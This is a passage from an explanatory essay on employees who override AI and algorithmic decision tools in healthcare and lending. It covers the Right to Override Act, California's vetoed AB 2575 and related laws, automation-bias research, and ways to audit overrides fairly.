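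A claims adjuster punished for going above a Colossus range would have to rely mainly on her state's whistleblower law or its version of the public-policy claim. Some states would require evidence that the insurer was breaking the law, and a disagreement about the value of a neck injury is unlikely to be enough.

### What would the Right to Override Act change?

The federal Right to Override Act, S. 2997, would make the override itself a protected act. It covers licensed or certified clinicians and health plans' reviewers, as well as doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital but aren't its employees.

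The U.S. Senate bill would probably protect care coordinators, who are usually licensed nurses or therapists. Its definition of clinical decision support covers software that learns from data and produces a prediction to support decisions, which is broad enough to include a length-of-stay predictor such as nH Predict. The bill wouldn't protect underwriters or people who value car injury claims.

Employers would have to let clinicians promptly override an output when, in their own judgement, doing so is appropriate for the patient, and train staff in how to override the software and where it may be biased. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union members where there is a union, would meet every quarter to review how the policies were working.

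The bill's limit on sharing override data about identifiable staff also covers groups whose members people could reasonably guess, so it might prohibit a report on a night shift with three nurses. Under this rule, naviHealth could hardly have applied its 1% target to individual coordinators, because supervisors needed to see each coordinator's variance.

The same rule would make it harder to find a nurse whose overrides were harming patients. The hospital could still review how well the software performed. The bill's exception for legal proceedings would help only after the harm had happened. A better rule might let a small clinical review team see the names but withhold them from the managers who decide on pay.

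The burden of proof is one of the most important parts of the bill, although it appears only as a reference to an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law's two-step test:

1. The employee has to show that the protected act was a contributing factor in the punishment. It doesn't need to be the main reason.
2. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

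Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode an alert and was also late for work six times. If the override contributed to the decision, the hospital would need strong evidence that it dismisses nurses for six late arrivals alone. It would probably lose if other nurses had kept their jobs after ten late arrivals.

Disciplining her for a careless override could also be risky for the hospital, because the bill protects an override she judges appropriate and doesn't expressly require that judgement to be reasonable. A hospital's safest approach would be to consistently discipline nurses who fail to examine a deteriorating patient, whether or not there was an alert.

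The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation of the employment protections, or $769,870 for a repeat. The employee could also sue in federal court without waiting for the department. If a nurse who earned $10,000 a month was out of work for six months, the court could award:

Back pay = 6 × $10,000 = $60,000

Upper limit with triple damages = 3 × $60,000 = $180,000

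A court could add $5,000 to $20,000 in statutory damages for the adverse action and give the employee her job back while the case continued. An employer that punished someone for complaining about a violation would face statutory damages of $10,000 to $100,000. Employers couldn't force these claims into private arbitration, and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

The bill doesn't protect against a malpractice claim over an override. A hospital might therefore have to pay for a nurse's negligent override and then defend itself against a claim from her if it disciplined her. The California bill would have expressly protected a clinician who is blamed after following a wrong output, but this bill doesn't.

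### How did AB 2575 change before it passed?

Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. An early version, which the Assembly's labour committee considered in April, protected a worker who overrode an output or asked to override it. The next version added workers who followed technology that their employer had approved. The legislature narrowed the bill a great deal before passing it:

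| | Early April version | Text passed on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Protected acts | Overriding, asking to override, or complying | Overriding or relying |
| When retaliation is unlawful | When it is based on the protected act | When it is based solely on the protected act |
| Tools covered | Hardware or software used for medical or nursing care | AI that aids clinical decisions on timing of care, diagnosis or treatment |
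| Information that staff must get about each tool | A long list | None |
| Ban on using technology to replace a worker's judgement | Yes | No |

The word "solely" made the biggest difference. The nurse in the earlier example who was late would probably have lost under this version, because the hospital had a second reason to dismiss her. Most employees have something in their record that an employer could cite as a second reason. When naviHealth dismissed Amber Lynch, the reasons included late paperwork as well as the length-of-stay target. The bill wouldn't have covered her anyway, since she worked for an insurer's contractor and didn't provide direct patient care.

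The legislature also dropped the words "request to override". That could have mattered to a nurse like Beebe, who needed a doctor's approval. If she had asked and been refused, she wouldn't have overridden anything, so a hospital could have argued that the bill didn't protect her.

The enrolled text of AB 2575, the version sent to the governor, still required staff to follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept or defer to an output, or to refrain from overriding it. This exception might or might not cover a rule that a nurse can override an alert only with a doctor's approval. The nurse could argue that the rule required her to refrain from overriding the alert until a doctor agreed, while the hospital could argue that it allowed overrides and only set out how to make them.

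This table compares how the two bills would probably have treated some typical disputes:

| Reason for the punishment | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse examines the patient and dismisses an alert | Protected | Protected |
| The override and repeated lateness | Protected, unless the hospital proves it would have acted on the lateness alone | Probably not protected |
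| A nurse asks to override an output and the doctor refuses | Probably protected | Doubtful |
| A nurse follows an output that turns out to be wrong | Not expressly protected | Protected, if that is the only reason |
| An insurer's care coordinator approves more days than predicted | Probably protected | Not protected |
| An underwriter approves an applicant below the cut-off | Not protected | Not protected |

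### Who supported the bill, and who opposed it?

The California Nurses Association and the state's federation of labour unions sponsored AB 2575. Consumer and privacy groups, including Consumer Watchdog and Oakland Privacy, supported it. Opponents included the state's medical, hospital and radiology associations, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

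Doctors had reasons to oppose the bill even though it protected clinical judgement. Many employ other staff or choose software for their own practices, and the bill would also have limited their use of the superseding-cause defence. The final text exempted malpractice claims against licensed professionals who provide direct care, which partly addressed that concern.

The technology groups argued that a ban on replacing professional judgement could discourage hospitals from using software that screens scans for cancer, because the software does some of a radiologist's work. This was a good objection to the early version, and the legislature removed the ban.

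The California Hospital Association wrote to senators on 18 August that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" without supervision, and would leave hospitals unable to correct clinicians' mistakes. The final text doesn't support the claim about correcting mistakes, because staff still had to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could have given the Labor Commissioner evidence that a nurse hadn't met it. The association also objected to disclosure requirements that the legislature removed before the final vote.

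A narrower version of the hospitals' argument is stronger. Even if a hospital would probably win, it might hesitate to question a bad override when the nurse could file a complaint and start an investigation. That could delay a review that would show whether her judgement or the software was at fault. This concern is greater under the federal bill, which is much easier for an employee to use.

### Was the governor's objection a good one?

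The Assembly gave AB 2575 final approval on 31 August, by 51 votes to 16. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, saying the Labor Commissioner would have to decide clinical questions. That objection applied only to the ban on retaliation. According to Nonalgorithmic, his message didn't mention the superseding-cause provision, so we don't know whether he would have signed that provision as a separate bill.

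The legislature had tried to avoid the problem he described. Under the enrolled text, the commissioner had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care, although she could consider evidence of other reasons for the employer's action.

That distinction would have worked in some cases. If a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse for not examining a patient, the commissioner would need little medical knowledge to check the notes, interview witnesses and find out whether the hospital had disciplined other nurses for the same failure when there was no alert to override.

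The case is harder if everyone agrees that the nurse examined the patient but the hospital says she did it badly. If her examination was plainly adequate, the hospital's explanation looks like an excuse, but the commissioner would need someone to tell her whether it was adequate. The legislature could fix this weakness by letting the commissioner consult the nursing or medical board.

Under Texas's "safe harbor" law, a nurse who believes in good faith that an instruction would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a nursing peer review committee to consider it. Her employer can't punish her for asking. Managers must take the committee's view into account when deciding on discipline, but a nurse administrator can reject it if she believes in good faith that the committee was wrong.

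This puts the clinical question to people who can answer it. It works less well for a sepsis alert, when the nurse may have only minutes to act, and it wasn't written with software in mind. Still, it would be a useful model for a revised AB 2575, perhaps with the review held after an override instead of before it.

National Nurses United said the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The union didn't mention the whistleblower laws and contracts that still protect many nurses. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* said the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed", but omitted the bill's qualifier "solely".

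### What did California sign instead?

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill on clinicians' independent judgement. An April version, summarised in the California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a model's output. The signed law requires health facilities to take only reasonable steps to ensure this. It also bars AI from independently doing work that requires a clinician's licence.

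AB 1979 might still help an employee fired for an override. In California, an employee who claims that her dismissal violated public policy has to base that policy on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. A nurse could now cite AB 1979, which requires her employer to preserve clinicians' judgement, and argue that firing her for using that judgement defeats the law's purpose. The hospital would reply that the law creates no such right, and that the governor rejected a bill that would have created one. The nurse's argument is decent, but a court might not accept it.

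Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). He had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, the year before because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce criticised SB 947 as too broad as well.

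SB 947 isn't limited to health care, so it could help an underwriter or a claims adjuster as well as a nurse. Suppose a bank's software calculates how often each underwriter departs from the credit score and automatically sends a formal warning to anyone above 5%. The bank would now need a person to take part in the decision to warn. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that "real people review automated employment actions".

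The law would protect the underwriter less if a manager received 40 such warnings and signed them all in 20 minutes. The bank could argue that a person had made the decision, as a lender might argue against a refused applicant under Article 22 of the GDPR. The law also doesn't appear to stop the manager from reading the underwriter's file carefully and then dismissing her for overriding the score too often. An automatic cut to her bonus might also fall outside the law if a court decided that a bonus formula isn't discipline.

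Human review can still be useful when the software has measured the wrong thing. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health system Kaiser Permanente. She said she had struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. A manager who listened to a few of her calls could correct for that. Overrides would need the same kind of review, because a simple count would make an employee who made ten well-judged overrides in a month look worse than a colleague who made two careless ones.

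Johnson reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for in California that year, but both of the bills Newsom vetoed were meant to protect health workers. Other states have mostly regulated the use of AI in care without protecting staff who disagree with it. A 2025 Oregon law bars the use of the title "nurse" for software. A Texas law from the same year requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates, but a nurse punished for doing so would have to rely on the state's older safe-harbour and whistleblower rules.

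## When is it fair to hold staff to a model?

An employer can fairly hold staff to a model that makes better decisions than they do, as long as staff can still act on relevant facts the model leaves out. The employer should also take the blame when the model is wrong. Punishing staff simply for overriding the model is much harder to justify, because the choice to override or follow it doesn't show how careful an employee was.

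### Consistency, favouritism and better results

Suppose two applicants both score 640 at a bank with a cut-off of 650, and their finances are otherwise the same. One file goes to an underwriter who approves one in 10 applicants below the cut-off, and the other to a colleague who approves one in 50. The first applicant is five times as likely to get a loan, only because of who handles her file. Holding both underwriters to the score removes that difference.

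Holding staff to a model also leaves less room for favouritism. Exceptions may go to people who know how to ask for them, or whom the employee likes. The Chinese loan officers did worse with borrowers they had a personal connection to, and a firm rule would have given them a polite way to refuse a friend. But giving staff a score without a rule for using it may not make them fairer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people judged criminal defendants with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

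If the model is more accurate than the staff, their overrides also harm people on average, even when the staff mean well. A care coordinator who keeps a recovered patient in a nursing home exposes him to infections he could have avoided. Her confidence in her own judgement doesn't justify imposing extra mistakes on other people. This argument depends on the job, though, since the lenders with a slider did better when they departed from the model.

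### What can a strict rule cost people?

One objection is that people are owed attention to their own circumstances. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people need room to understand, question and reshape decisions about them, as well as sound judgement from the doctor or caseworker. For example, a patient who can't climb the stairs at home should be able to tell someone who can act on it.

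The usual reply is that people generalise too. An underwriter who trusts an applicant because he has had the same job for ten years is also predicting from how similar people behaved. So relying on statistics isn't disrespectful in itself. The objection is stronger when the employer has relevant evidence about a particular person and won't let staff use it.

Staff can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares their position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

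Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Unlike ordinary scapegoating, this doesn't require anyone to choose a culprit, because the division of work between people and machines can be enough to make the operator appear to be at fault.

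A nurse is in a similar position if her hospital reduces her control over a patient's care by disciplining her for overriding a sepsis model, but still holds her fully responsible for the patient.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how control affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They had also made more accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the software never removed the correct action. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, and were no more accurate.

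Real models aren't always right, and these participants weren't experts. Still, the experiment suggests that an employer could have a good reason to remove discretion, but shouldn't then treat the employee as the person who decided. Faas and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-choices", which leave someone nominally in charge without a meaningful option, and a nurse who could lose her job for overriding a model is close to that position.

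The third objection concerns moral distress, a term the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced in a 1984 book on nursing. People feel it when they believe they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it very hard to do. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Senator Markey said he had heard from nurses who can't override clinical software without permission. If one of these nurses has to give a treatment she thinks will hurt her patient, she must take part in the harm as well as watch it.

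Moral distress harms employees, but it doesn't show that they were right. An underwriter may feel terrible about refusing a likeable applicant who would have defaulted. An employer can reduce the distress without allowing every override, for example by offering a quick second opinion.

### How far do the two sides conflict?

Consistency and individual attention conflict less than they seem to. Refusing two applicants who both score 630 isn't consistent treatment if one scores low only because another person's debt was wrongly counted as hers. A rule for correcting such errors makes decisions more consistent and gives that applicant the attention she is owed.

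Many good overrides could become rules. If underwriters keep making an exception for the same well-founded reason, the lender should add that exception to its policy. Otherwise, it will benefit only customers whose underwriter thinks of it.

Fairness and cost conflict when individual attention is expensive. If an interview costs a lender $100 and one interview in 200 reveals a wrongly refused applicant, the lender spends $20,000 to find each such applicant. A written appeal might be enough for a small loan, but a conversation is easier to justify for a patient who may be going home to stairs he can't climb.

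An employee sometimes has a strong hunch that she can't connect to any fact. If such hunches have done worse than the model in past cases, her employer can fairly tell her not to act on them, even though she will sometimes be right. Some applicants or patients will suffer because she followed the model, but more would suffer if all staff acted on their hunches. In return, the employer should accept that it made the decision and not blame her for the result.

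### Careless compliance deserves the same scrutiny

Whether an employee followed a model or overrode it, her employer should ask whether she took reasonable care to find out if it was right. Here is how that might apply to a nurse and a sepsis model:

| | She follows the model | She overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | Examines the patient and agrees with the low score | Examines the patient, finds a harmless cause for his fast pulse and dismisses the alert |
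| **Careless** | Accepts a low score without looking at a patient who is visibly ill | Dismisses the alert without looking at the patient |

A hospital that only counts overrides doesn't distinguish between two nurses who dismissed an alert, even if one of them ignored a very ill patient.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two ways of wrongly following a machine. An employee may fail to check evidence that was easy to find, which resembles negligence. Or she may know of contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway, which they see as a failure of her duty to exercise judgement. They don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. An employee who followed a wrong output to meet an adherence target seems to deserve the same allowance, since she was deferring to her employer more than to the software.

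People often follow wrong outputs even when nobody penalises them for disagreeing. In an experiment reported in *Automation*, written for NASA in the 1990s, Skitka told students on a simulated flight task that a computer aid could be wrong but their other instruments were always right. When the two conflicted, the students followed the computer an average of 3.92 times out of six. Professionals do this too. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

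It is less clear that holding people accountable prevents this. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a summary of two flight-simulator experiments from 1996, reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Those who did better already felt accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment, reported in *Check the box!*, in which reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility didn't help either, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did.

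An employer can fairly discipline a flagrant case of careless compliance, but it would probably prevent more errors by changing the work. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias depends partly on motivational and organisational factors, which the organisation using the system controls. Workload and performance targets are examples.

### Letting staff make small adjustments

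An employer can let staff change a model's output within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more for more accurate forecasts.

In the first experiment, some participants who chose the model could change each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and others could change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. The second experiment tested limits of ten, five and two percentiles. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the idea with forecasts of bicycle rentals:

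| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it within limits |
|---|---|---|
| First test-score experiment | 32% | 73–76% |
| Second test-score experiment | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

In the second experiment, almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its output by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust it by up to ten. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect in the bicycle experiment, so having some control seems to matter more than getting an explanation.

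A third experiment, with 818 people, compared the accuracy of different methods after participants had tried one and seen their results:

| Method participants chose | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to ten percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Their own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two methods is too small to matter. Limited changes didn't improve on the model, but they did little damage, and allowing them led more people to use it. Participants chose their method, which might have affected these averages. But the researchers chose at random whether to offer each person limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better overall.

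None of the participants were professional forecasters, and they had the same information as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people know something important that the model doesn't. If a coordinator can add only two days to a 17-day prediction but a patient needs five more, she needs a way to request a larger change. Staff can only accept or reject a sepsis alert, so they can't make a small adjustment to it.

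Staff could misuse small adjustments by routinely adding the maximum for customers they like. Employers could misuse them too. If a two-percentile adjustment makes staff as willing to accept the model as a ten-percentile one, a manager can make them feel in control while changing almost nothing, and then tell a regulator that staff were free to disagree with the model.

### Do written reasons help?

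Lenders already use reason codes to find out which kinds of override work. There is some evidence that staff who can give reasons make better overrides, since the Chinese loan officers did better on loans where they had written longer comments. But they may have written more because they knew more, so requiring longer comments might not improve decisions.

Asking staff to explain a random sample of all their decisions, whether or not they followed the model, means that overriding creates no extra paperwork. It also takes much less time than explaining every decision. At one minute each, reasons for 1,050 decisions would take 17.5 hours, but reasons for a random tenth would take less than two hours.

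Staff can game this by learning which reasons managers accept, or by having a language model write plausible ones. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language-model applications, describes how human review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent. A reviewer should therefore compare a sample of the reasons with the files, for example by checking for a bank statement when the reason given is "verified savings".

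### What does an audit of overrides miss?

Suppose staff accept a model's output 1,000 times and override it 50 times. Suppose also that 5% of the acceptances and 20% of the overrides are wrong:

| | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Errors found by reviewing only overrides | Errors found by also reviewing 100 random acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptances | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | About 5 |

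A manager who reviews only the overrides will find ten mistakes, all by people who disagreed with the model, and may decide to restrict overrides. But 50 of the 60 wrong decisions were acceptances. If each decision is a simple yes or no, the other 40 overrides corrected errors by the model, so restricting overrides could make things much worse:

Wrong decisions with overrides = 50 + 10 = 60

Wrong decisions if staff had always complied = 50 + 40 = 90

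A random sample of 100 acceptances would reveal the problem:

Expected errors in the sample = 100 × 5% = 5

Estimated errors among all acceptances = 5 × 10 = 50

The sample would contain between two and eight errors about nine times out of ten, and would contain none less than 1% of the time. That is precise enough to show that wrongful compliance is common. The manager shouldn't simply combine the two reviews, because 15 errors in 150 files would suggest an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 5.7% (60 out of 1,050).

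The sample is too small to judge individual nurses. If five nurses each made 200 of the acceptances, the audit would cover about 20 per nurse. Even if all five were equally careful, each would have about a 36% chance of showing no errors and an 8% chance of showing three or more.

Reviewing all 150 cases at 15 minutes each would take 37.5 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for the overrides alone. If there were thousands of overrides, the employer could review a random sample of those too. It should choose the cases after staff have decided them, or staff will take extra care over the ones they expect someone to check. A small sample will miss rare disasters, so the employer should separately review successful appeals and unexpected returns to hospital.

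The auditors may trust the model too much, as Dratsch's radiologists did. They should judge each case before they see the model's output or the employee's decision. Even then, when an employee accepts the model's output, the auditors can't tell whether she agreed with it or deferred to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't measure someone's reliance on AI advice when her first opinion already matched it. If staff recorded an opinion before seeing the model's output in some cases, the employer could see how often they changed their minds and whether they should have.

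### Judging staff on results over many cases

A single bad result is weak evidence of an employee's judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) criticises the common practice of calling reliance on AI appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right. It proposes judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, which an employee can assess when she makes the decision.

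It takes many cases to distinguish an underwriter's skill from luck. Suppose two underwriters approve loans below the cut-off, and 8% of the more skilled underwriter's loans default, compared with 12% of the other's. After 50 such loans each, there is about a 30% chance that the less skilled underwriter will have the same number of defaults or fewer. After 500 each, the chance falls to about 2%. An underwriter who approves five such loans a week would need almost two years to reach 500, and the bank would then have to wait to see who repays.

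There is some evidence that this kind of evaluation helps. After the Chinese lender began counting defaults in its officers' evaluations, the officers made better use of private information but did worse on complicated applications.

Staff can improve their results by avoiding difficult cases or passing them to colleagues. Assigning cases at random makes this harder. The employer also has to count both kinds of mistake, because a coordinator judged only on unnecessary nursing-home days can score well by sending everyone home early.

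### Keeping override logs out of discipline

The U.S. Senate's Right to Override Act would stop most sharing of override data about identifiable clinicians. None of the experiments described here tested a rule like this. The best indirect evidence is from Almog's experiment, in which freelancers became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

Aviation has a comparable arrangement for mistakes. US pilots can report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way, but not for crimes or accidents. Override logs are different because software collects them automatically, so an employer can see overrides without relying on staff to report them, though it still needs staff to keep overriding the model when they think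 it is wrong.

A hospital could let only a clinical review team see which staff overrode the model, so that dangerous overrides are still noticed. The team would refer a nurse's case to her manager only if it found careless judgement, whether she had followed the model or overridden it. The manager would get the facts of that case but not her override rate. A bank could use a similar arrangement, but EU rules require some banks to analyse overrides by person, so their risk teams would still need the names.

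A manager who wants to punish overrides can still ask colleagues which staff made them, or give a vague reason such as poor teamwork. Someone outside the management line should therefore compare the pay, reviews and dismissals of frequent overriders with those of similar staff. If the frequent overriders do worse even though audits find their decisions just as careful, the employer is probably still penalising overrides.
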